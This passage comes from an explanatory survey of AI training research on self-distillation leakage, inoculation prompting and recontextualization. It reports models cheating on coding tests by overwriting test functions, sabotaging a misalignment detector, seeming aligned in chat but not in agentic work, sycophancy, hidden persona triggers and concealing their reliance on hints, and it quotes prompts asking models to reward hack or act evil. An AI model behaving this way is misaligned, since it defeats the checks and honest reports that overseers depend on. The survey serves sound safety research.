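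In the first results, OPSD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 36.7% to 43.9% within 50 updates, though the score had slipped to 41.1% by the end of training. OPSD used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%.

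### Leakage as mutual information

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, measure leakage by how much the hidden information R changes the teacher's prediction of the next token Yₜ, beyond what the problem X and the earlier tokens already reveal. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(Yₜ; R | X, earlier tokens). They prove that the training loss is the sum of two parts:

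OPSD loss = L* + I(Yₜ; R | X, earlier tokens).

L* is the distance between the student's prediction and the teacher's prediction averaged over all the solutions that could have come with the problem. The student can reduce L* to zero, but it can't reduce the mutual information because that depends only on the teacher.

In the puzzle, suppose the student can narrow n down to four numbers but cannot choose between them. The teacher has the solution and gives the right number a probability of 100%. The teacher's prediction averages 25% for each number across the four possible solutions, and the student can do no better than match that average. The mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the student could work out n by itself, the solution would add nothing and the mutual information would be zero. The measure therefore depends on what the student can work out as well as on what the teacher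 knows.

The same analysis explains how leakage builds up. At first, the student may give some probability to numbers that the puzzle rules out. The teacher rejects these whatever the solution is, so the updates consistently lower their probability and accuracy rises quickly. Once the student gives each of the four remaining numbers 25%, it has nothing legitimate left to learn, but the updates continue. If the solution is 17, an update raises 17 in proportion to 75 (100 − 25) and lowers each of the others in proportion to 25. These changes would cancel if the student saw the puzzle equally often with each of the four solutions. In practice, each problem comes with one solution, so the network can lower its loss only by memorizing which solution goes with which problem.

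Updating the teacher to match the student can make this worse, because the teacher absorbs the student's new habits and passes them back. But Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, kept the teacher frozen, and their students still ended up worse than they started when both copies ran in the same mode.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues matched the prediction. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell, while the student increasingly referred to a solution it had never received. In one answer, it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation." The gap between teacher and student hardly narrowed, but it shrank steadily when the teacher was a separate model that saw only the problem. Training on only the teacher's most likely token produced even more leakage.

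### Hints that appear only in training

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service and travel-planning agents with hints taken from the successful runs of a much larger model. A hint could be the larger model's full list of actions, only the names of the tools it used, or a summary. The researchers searched the agents' messages for words such as "hint" and "secret information." The share of runs with such words again rose during training, for every type of hint, but it didn't rise when the researchers tested the agents without hints.

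The two findings are compatible because the teacher in this method produces the training runs with the hint in hand, so its references are to a real hint. In OPSD, the student writes every answer without the solution, so its references are made up. A word search misses an agent that relies on hidden information without mentioning it, so the result doesn't rule out subtler leakage.

### What the gains came from

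*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu et al., 2026) repeated the SDPO and OPSD experiments with stricter controls. The original SDPO study had trained and tested on the same programming problems, withholding only half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead set aside half of the problems for testing. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

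| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's gains mostly carried over to unseen test cases for the training problems, so the overfitting would not have shown up in the original study. The model also produced fewer distinct solutions per problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

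OPSD's gains have a different explanation. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out long working before they answer. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, which gave the teacher a second advantage. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two advantages. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for Qwen3-8B students with thinking off. These students scored 19.3% before training.

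| What the teacher received | Teacher thinking | Teacher not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The students improved only when the teacher used thinking mode, and they improved most when the teacher had no solution. They had apparently learned to think even with their own thinking mode off. Their answers grew several times longer, and in some cases up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that normally closes a thinking section.

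Qiu and Agarwal reached the same conclusion independently. With a thinking teacher, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher, respectively, when the teacher did not have the solution. Yet the solution made the teacher itself far more capable. On problems that the model had failed 12 times, the teacher's attempts succeeded 41% to 64% of the time with the solution and at most 3% without it. But when asked whether a student's partial solution was correct so far, the teacher caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even with the full solution for comparison. A teacher can continue correctly from a bad step by following the solution, without recognizing that the step was bad.

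Adhinarta and colleagues also found that OPSD's updates on Qwen models point slightly away from the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. This is weak evidence about the final result, because the comparison holds only for a very small first step and some of the same updates later produced large gains.

Hidden information helps in some settings. Penaloza and colleagues tested a version of self-distillation that keeps the task reward and adds a penalty for differing from the teacher, which is the same model given a hint. Without the hint, teacher and student are identical and the penalty is zero, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a fair control. Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% with hints and 27.5% without on new travel-planning tasks, and 27.3% with hints and 23.9% without on new retail tasks. Their main method, which trains on the teacher's runs, reached 44.1% on travel and 31.1%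 on retail in its best versions. These hints carried knowledge from a stronger model, which a model doesn't get by rereading a textbook solution on its own.

### Which hints help

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it from the inputs it has once deployed. They take this rule from robotics. In a driving experiment, one agent learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera showed most of what the first agent knew. Imitation fails when the teacher acts on something the student can't perceive.

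By this rule, a bare final answer is the worst hint, and a plan or a list of partial steps is much better. Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The weaker model scored 63.0% on a Chinese-language exam benchmark when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3% when the teacher had hints about the steps that left the calculations to the student. They acknowledge that the evidence for their full ranking is incomplete. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) makes a similar case for showing the teacher the structure of a problem, since a full solution also ties the teacher to one order of steps and one set of calculations.

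*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza et al., 2026) compared 16 kinds of hint for agents doing household chores in ALFWorld, tasks in simulated apps, and retail customer service. Complete records of a successful run generally worked better than summaries or checklists, even though they reveal more of the solution. Agents may be an exception because they can discover much of what such a record contains, such as which cupboard holds the cup, by looking around. The extra detail was less helpful, and sometimes harmful, for a model that already reasons at length.

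Zou and colleagues found that a hint can't be judged reliably by how much it improves the teacher's own success rate, because the teacher can exploit the hint. In ALFWorld, the teacher sometimes copied the last action of the recorded run and skipped the steps before it. In the retail tasks, it could copy the answer from the hint without updating the store's database. For two of the three students in ALFWorld, hints that helped the teacher more tended to help the student less.

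A measure based on mistakes did better. It calculates how much the hint lowers the probability of the student's words at steps a judge has marked as errors, compared with the same point in other attempts at the task. It correlated positively with the student's later performance in all nine combinations of student and benchmark, though the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94.

The location of a mistake may matter more than what the hint says about it. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on financial problems. When the model failed, a frozen copy with access to the answer found the first wrong step and wrote a short critique. They cut the attempt off just before that step, gave the critique to the teacher and trained the student on the next 100 tokens. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 points with these critiques and by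 3.4 points when they replaced every critique with "Your mistake is conceptual."

The critiques also did about as well as full reference solutions (72.2% against 70.4%). But the placebo still contained privileged information, because the frozen copy had used the answer to decide where to cut, and knowing where an attempt goes wrong is itself a hint.

### Reducing the leak

One remedy is to hide parts of the solution. *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) divides a reference solution into short spans and makes several copies, each with different spans masked at random. The teacher makes a prediction from each copy, and the student learns from the average of these predictions. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, the ideal target is an average over many solutions. Averaging over masked copies imitates that target when only one solution is available. The method also trains less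 on tokens where this average is unreliable.

Averaging over masked copies made the teacher more favorable to correct solutions that differed from the reference, while a single masked copy had little effect. After training with MASS, Qwen3-8B averaged 73.2% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 69.0% for OPSD and 66.0% before training. OLMo-7B averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.1% for OPSD and 61.3% before training. Liu and colleagues compared MASS with other methods that use privileged information. Teachers without solutions did well in the earlier experiments, so comparing MASS with one of them would show how much the masked solution contributes.

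Another remedy, Purified OPSD, tries to subtract the leak by adding a teacher that is given the solution but not the problem. That teacher's predictions can't come from understanding the problem, so the method discounts them. Qiu and Agarwal tested this with thinking switched on for both teacher and student, where a teacher without the solution would have had nothing to teach. After 100 updates, models trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while those trained with ordinary OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. The gains are small, but they are some of the clearest evidence that a worked solution can improve a student's unaided reasoning.

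Yang and colleagues let the reward decide whether to reinforce an attempt and use the teacher only to divide the credit among its tokens. If the attempt succeeded, each token's weight is

w = P_teacher(token) / P_student(token),

and if it failed, the ratio is inverted. A token that rises from 50% to 60% once the teacher sees the answer gets a weight of 1.2 in a successful attempt. The hidden answer can change the size of an update but never its direction. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, this method, RLSD, averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for OPSD.

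The improvement is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The researchers kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2 and initially blended them half and half with equal credit, so no token's credit changed by more than 10%. They then phased the weights out over the first 50 of 200 updates. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, MASS also outscored RLSD by 2.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.5 on OLMo-7B.

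Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint is the most direct remedy, but it seems to accomplish the least. Penaloza and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each forbidden word, which made mentions somewhat less common and left task performance unchanged. Some of the prompting strategies in *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains a model to write research proposals, nearly eliminated references to the hidden material. But a model can still use a source without naming it. In a trace from an early experiment by Penaloza and colleagues, the agent's reasoning includes the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically."

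### Testing for leakage

The basic test is to give the trained model new problems without the hint, including problems from other subjects. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained a model on one of four sciences, SDPO and GRPO produced similar average scores in the training subject. In the other subjects and in tool use, SDPO lowered average accuracy by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

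An engineer can use the placebo test for critiques here too, by training one copy without the hint and another with a hint from a different problem. These comparisons need to run long enough, because early results can mislead. In the experiments by Qiu and Agarwal, students whose thinking teacher had the solution were 1 to 2 points ahead after 20 updates but behind after 100.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. Robert and Qader cite a case in which self-distillation raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. They trace the drop partly to words such as "wait" and "maybe." A teacher model that is given the answer doesn't need to express doubt, so training makes these words less likely, and the student reconsiders less often. A model trained this way to give business advice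 might sound certain about plans it should question.

Some leaks are visible in the labels before any training. Qiu and Agarwal had judges read the solutions that their teacher wrote to the hardest problems. The judges found that a third closely copied the reference and fewer than half were self-contained derivations. The teacher had the right answers, but much of its reasoning would have been a poor example for a student without the reference.

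For advice, an engineer can keep the plan fixed and vary the outcome. The labeler would assess the same bakery plan once after reading that the business failed and once after reading that it thrived. Any consistent difference between the two assessments comes from the outcome. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since reading about the failure could prompt the labeler to notice the $6 loss. A second reader who knows only the plan can then check each criticism against it. That reader would confirm the $6 loss but probably reject the complaint about the short menu.

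## Changing the prompt a response is trained on

STaR deletes its hints before training, so the model trains on an answer paired with a different prompt from the one that produced it. Engineers can change any part of a prompt in the same way, while keeping the answer and its score.

The simplest version is context distillation. An engineer adds an instruction such as "Check the arithmetic before praising a plan," and the assistant warns a baker that her plan loses $6 on each box. The engineer then deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the assistant on the plan and the warning. If c is the instruction, x the plan and y the warning, the assistant draws y from π(y | c, x), and training raises log π(y | x). After enough examples, the assistant checks the arithmetic without the instruction. Developers have used this method to make chatbots helpful and harmless without a long prompt in every conversation.

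The instruction is privileged information, but it leaks less than a worked solution. Because the instruction is the same for every plan, the assistant can learn to act on it without seeing it.

Two newer methods train the model under an instruction that invites bad behavior. In all three methods, the instruction is absent when people use the model.

| Method | Instruction when the model writes the answer | Instruction in training |
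|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | "Check the arithmetic" | None |
| Inoculation prompting | Usually none | "Flatter the user" |
| Recontextualization | "Be candid" | "Flatter the user" |

### Requesting the flaw

Inoculation prompting is meant for data that teaches something useful along with a bad habit, such as flattery. Praise in response to a neutral question implies that the assistant flatters people unasked. If the training prompt requests flattery, the same praise only shows that the assistant follows instructions.

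Two groups developed the method in 2025 and published papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a toy case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

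They then turned to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior comes to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this spread for three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a drop in emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

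The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four habits that a model might pick up from flawed training data.

| Training data | Unwanted habit | Example of an inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Cheating on tests | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
| Restaurant reviews in which ambiance goes with high scores | Scoring by ambiance | "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment" |
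| Math answers to users who are always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" |

With a suitable prompt, the method reduced all four habits and mostly preserved the useful skill. Every training answer in the coding task cheated, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. The model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad answers. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much less well.

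On the math task, just replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that produces the most bad behavior before training. The correlation between how much bad behavior a prompt produced beforehand and how well it worked was 0.57 for cheating and for sycophancy, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the reviews. But the rule isn't reliable. One untuned base model never cheated in response to any of the prompts, and several of them still protected it.

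Reducing a habit doesn't teach a model the behavior that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user on a version of the math task that ruled out shortcuts.

### Why a request weakens the lesson

Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the assistant has two possible answers to the bakery plan, and chooses praise 10% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time after "Flatter the user." The update from a training example of praise is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to praise, so it is proportional to 0.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it.

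Two results suggest that the meaning of the prompt matters. A prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of the coding errors, did not prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers also taught a small model to speak Spanish after "You are Bob." Afterward, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a prompt that explicitly mentioned the language. A similar link between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

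A member of the project behind the second paper gives a related account in a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that matching the instruction to the behavior keeps the model obedient. The commenter now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

Part of the benefit may come simply from the model tying what it learns to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that this can happen with any fixed prompt, and to good traits as well as bad ones. Rewording the prompt from example to example restored the good traits but brought back some of the bad ones. The tie to the prompt can't explain the whole benefit, because irrelevant prompts did much worse than relevant ones in both original papers.

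### Triggers that nobody chose

Anyone who supplies the inoculation prompt can bring the bad behavior back, as with the "bad" marker in tagged pretraining, and other prompts can bring it back too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions with an unusual formatting request. When asked their name with the same formatting request, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time.

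The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven then gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. But with the inoculation prompt restored, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave it almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters," which has the opposite meaning. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, only close variants of it triggered the persona.

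An engineer testing the model with ordinary prompts would miss all of this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find the triggers. The prompts that best revived a habit put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted triggers better than similarity of wording or meaning, although the experiments covered only two habits and one family of models.

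### Keeping the trigger out of reach

In ordinary inoculation, every training prompt requests the bad habit, so no example shows good behavior without that request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add such examples. They take a small set without the bad habit, 5% of the data, and repeat it until it makes up a quarter of the training. These clean examples get varied prompts that don't request the habit, including some that forbid it. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

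Across six pairings of models and habits, this stratified version suppressed the habit more and, on average, preserved more of the useful behavior. Treating a flawed example as clean made the habit noticeably more common, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so inoculating doubtful examples is the safer choice.

A user can still type the inoculation prompt, though. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace it with a new token that users can't type. They teach a frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then use the token as the entire inoculation prompt and delete it before anyone uses the model. For one model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English request led to misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method.

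The behavior is still in the model. An automated search for trigger text, using access to the weights, revived it almost fully in one of three models and about halfway in another. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) teach a model the meaning of a new token earlier in training, using 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode. After later training on risky advice, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. Plain inoculation prompting worked better, and similar prompts could still bring back the risky advice.

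Some inoculation prompts fail because the model refuses them. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that asked for harmful advice often didn't elicit any, perhaps because the model refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

### Anthropic's test on reward hacking

The experiments described so far used fixed datasets. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. The model produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Further safety training made it appear aligned in chats but not in programming work.

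The researchers then changed the system prompt to allow cheating. Dubiński and colleagues, who compare this work with their own, report that the change reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Some prompts of this kind also ask the model to cheat. One in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and the explanation that this will help developers understand their training environments.

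The model saw the same prompt when it acted and when it learned, so this was not strictly relabeling. The Anthropic team also relabeled stored runs by adding permission to cheat, then fine-tuned a model on them. That model still became misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons for the better result in reinforcement learning, and tested two of them on models trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, with DeepSeek-V3.1 giving misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Anthropic's models wrote their own answers and reasoned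 before giving them.

Mallen also points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to cheat worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific requests for stored answers. A specific request requires knowing in advance how the model will cheat. One plausible reason for the different results is that a model given general permission often cheats because of it, while stored answers had some other cause that a vague prompt doesn't account for.

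Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

The 75% to 90% figure is for misalignment beyond the cheating itself. Results for cheating vary much more:

- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on number puzzles almost every time under the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.
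- In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that tests its code. Without any countermeasure it cheated 79% of the time. Some inoculated runs cheated rarely, while others learned the habit almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.
- In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models cheated on between 23% and 45% of coding tasks, depending on the test prompt. A model without protection reached 49.8% under its training prompt.

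### Recontextualization

In recontextualization, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior. The engineer scores the answers as usual, then trains the model on them under a prompt that permits or encourages the misbehavior. Good answers teach the model to behave well even when it has permission to misbehave. If the model games the score despite the first prompt, it learns to game it only with permission.

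The method doesn't require a better way of scoring responses, so it is useful when a flaw in the scoring is known but hard to fix. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, report that the method prevented four kinds of misbehavior: gaming the criteria for chat answers, writing special cases to pass faulty tests, overwriting the testing code, and sycophancy.

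In the first experiment, users gave GPT-4.1-mini a task and told it how they would grade the answer, often by a crude measure such as counting keywords. The model wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that scored best on that measure. Ordinary fine-tuning increased gaming. When the training prompt included the instruction "For fun, you should try to overfit your response to the evaluation criteria", fine-tuning on the same kind of data reduced gaming below its starting level. This general prompt worked better than one describing the specific trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

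The two prompts had to differ, because using one prompt for both steps increased gaming, even when that prompt encouraged it. Anthropic's result, which seems to contradict this, measured how far misalignment spread, while this experiment measured the gaming itself. The training methods also differed.

In the coding experiment, GPT-4.1-mini was given three tests for each problem, and the first was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so a correct program scored lower than one with a special case for the wrong test. The best results came from instructing the model to write a general solution when generating its answer, then training it on that answer with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests.

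To test the effect on sycophancy, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds with a reward that favored both quality and flattery. Recontextualized training matched ordinary training on quality and produced a less sycophantic model.

An early version of the work included a fifth experiment, with a lie detector, that is not among the paper's four settings. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with a reward model that scored lies above the truth when the detector missed them, and the detector caught only 70% of lies. Recontextualization seemed to reduce lying considerably, but the researchers later traced at least part of this effect to a training artifact. GRPO limits its updates by comparing an answer's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. The researchers' code calculated the two probabilities under different prompts, so the change of prompt alone could look like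 a large change in the model. Many answers then dropped out of the updates, which made the model learn less lying. Ordinary training with the same mismatch did about as well, and so did recontextualization with random prompts. The researchers now recommend a different calculation.

### What the changed prompts cost

A model trained on honest answers under the instruction "Lie to the user" might learn to ignore instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, only about 25% of the answers were deceptive at first, but every answer was paired with that instruction in training. The model became generally worse at following instructions. The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini. Ordinary training improved its score on an instruction-following test, while recontextualized training usually improved it less and sometimes lowered it slightly.

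Inoculation prompting sometimes has a similar drawback. When Wichers and colleagues applied it to data without the bad habit, the model's main skill didn't decline noticeably in any setting, but the model became worse at following instructions on the Reddit data.

If the reward is already sound, recontextualization can be worse than ordinary training. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training reduced it to 6.0%. The 1.6-point gap is about twice the standard error of either figure, so chance could account for some of it, and this experiment used the same flawed calculation. Still, there is a clear reason to expect some loss, because a sound reward leaves no misbehavior to prevent but the instructions are still mismatched.

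The two methods also affect deliberate misuse differently. Recontextualized models were harder to provoke into misbehavior. This is usually welcome, but it makes it harder for a developer to get a model to cheat in order to find flaws in a test. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Recontextualization makes the training prompt more permissive than the original. In a 2025 experiment, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner made it less permissive instead. Tan and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where removing explanatory context increased reward hacking. When GPT-4o-mini was given coding problems with one wrong test each and encouraged to pass the tests even if that took special cases, it cheated 28% of the time.

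The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, used a language model to catch any remaining cheating and checked the result by hand. This left 146 answers, each with its reasoning. They deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the edited prompts and these answers.

The model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training on the same answers with their original prompt made cheating less common. Filtering the outcomes perfectly therefore did not prevent the increase in cheating when the prompt was changed.

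The effect probably comes from the reasoning in the responses. Half of the 146 examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognized that one was wrong. In one example, the model considers a workaround for the incorrect tests, decides to write the correct logic first, and never adds the workaround. Deleting the prompt makes this focus on tests look unprompted, and training reinforces it.

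The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often before this training. For these two, the honest endings may have mattered more than the suspicious reasoning. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect therefore can't come only from subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through hidden patterns that mainly affect copies of itself.

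Readers raised several objections:

- **The filter may have missed some cheats.** The researchers replied that they had read many of the answers themselves, and had found and removed two or three cheats that the automated judge missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- **The reasoning may be so suspicious that the result is unsurprising.** Of ten examples drawn at random, the researchers considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.
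- **Filtering may favor problems that are hard to cheat on, where a model can talk about cheating without doing it.** The researchers answered that ten attempts per problem usually produced an honest answer even where cheating was common. They agreed to try choosing answers that don't mention tests. If that halved the mentions, they expected the effect to shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.
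- **One comparison was misleading.** The researchers had reported almost as much cheating from the honest answers as from ordinary training on answers that all cheated. But the cheating answers had kept the prompt that encouraged them, and such a prompt can act as an inoculation.

A reader also suggested training on the code without the reasoning. The researchers agreed this would be valuable. If cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be the only cause. They had tested only one coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and they don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

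*Steering RL Training* found a milder version of the problem without any change of prompt. The researchers used perfect labels to remove every successful cheat from Qwen3-4B's updates, but cheating still rose to 0.9%. Some correct solutions that included attempts to overwrite the test function stayed in the training data, and such attempts became more common. Penalizing the cheats instead of removing them kept cheating near zero.

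The same thing could happen in context distillation with a well-meant instruction. Suppose the engineer asks the bakery assistant to win the baker's trust, then keeps only the answers that mention the $6 loss. Every answer kept would contain the right warning, but the reasoning before it might be mostly about how to seem trustworthy. A filter that checks only the final answer would let that reasoning into the training data.

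## Whether relabeled data can teach values the behavior lacked

Correct answers can teach a bad habit, as the honest coding answers did after the researchers deleted part of the prompt. Alignment researchers would like to do the opposite, changing records of mediocre behavior so that a model trained on them learns good values. Whether this can work depends partly on what counts as a value.

A behavior is something a system does in a particular kind of situation, while a value is a disposition that still produces the right behavior in unfamiliar situations. If the bakery assistant warns about every plan that sells below cost, that is a behavior. If a novelist then asks the same assistant about her book's cover, and it points out that her contract gives away the film rights, it seems to have a more general disposition to tell people what they need to know, which we could call candor. Under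 this definition, the assistant can have a value without feeling anything, but tests that resemble the training data are weak evidence of one.

Recorded behavior can lack candor in three ways. The right answer, such as a warning, may be missing from the records, or it may be rare. The assistant may also have given the right answer for a reason other than candor, for example because the prompt said that an examiner would check the arithmetic. This last case is the hardest to notice because the recorded answer looks exactly like a candid one.

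### What new weights can and cannot do

Many forms of relabeling amount to changing how much each recorded answer counts. Suppose a dataset contains 100 answers to the bakery plan, with n(y) copies of answer y, and an engineer gives each copy a weight w(y). A learner that copies the weighted data will give answer y with probability

p(y) = w(y) n(y) / Σ w(y′) n(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

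| Answer | Times recorded | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 90 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Asks for more details | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| Warns that each box loses $6 | 1 | 32 | 64% |
| Warns, and asks whether the baker can afford to lose her savings | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The weights turn a rare warning into the most common answer, but they have no effect on the last answer, because 1,000 times zero is still zero. This is the coverage condition in its simplest form. It also explains why robots trained on wrong rewards could behave well only when their data contained good behavior. A weight also can't change the reason for an answer. If the assistant gave the single warning because it expected an examiner, the learner gets 32 times as much behavior with that motive.

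A neural network can escape this limit because its answers share internal features, so training on one answer changes the probability of others. Suppose a pretrained model praises the plan 90% of the time, gives the plain warning 9% of the time and gives the warning with the question about savings 1% of the time. Training on plain warnings might strengthen a feature that both warnings share, multiplying the weight of each by 10. The relative weights become 90, 90 and 10, so the probability of the answer about savings rises from 1% to 5.3%, even though that answer never appeared in the training data.

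The escape works only if the model already connects the two warnings and gives the unrecorded one some probability before training. The models that began with no chance of producing the movie quotation never learned it. The network must also generalize as the engineer intended. The same training could instead strengthen a feature for mentioning numbers, in which case the assistant would learn to do arithmetic but still wouldn't warn the novelist about losing her film rights.

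### How far a lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow such as insecure code starts behaving badly in general, is the best-known case of a model learning more than its training data contains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found the same spread under many conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and traced it to features inside the model that correspond to a type of character.

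Training can strengthen a whole character even when a narrow habit would fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) compared the two solutions. A model can learn the narrow one if training adds a penalty for changing its predictions too much. But ordinary training tends to find general misalignment, because the general solution fits the data better, holds up better under small disturbances to the model and has more influence on the kind of text found in pretraining.

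The reason for an act also affects how broadly a model generalizes from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI about the original experiments, the speaker describes a version of the training data in which users ask for the insecure code and explain why they need it. Models trained on that version showed almost no misalignment, similar to the effect of inoculation prompting.

Good traits can also generalize beyond the scenarios used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behavior improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure from users. But the models produced new behavior during training, so the result doesn't show that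 a fixed set of records would have been enough.

### Teaching Claude Why

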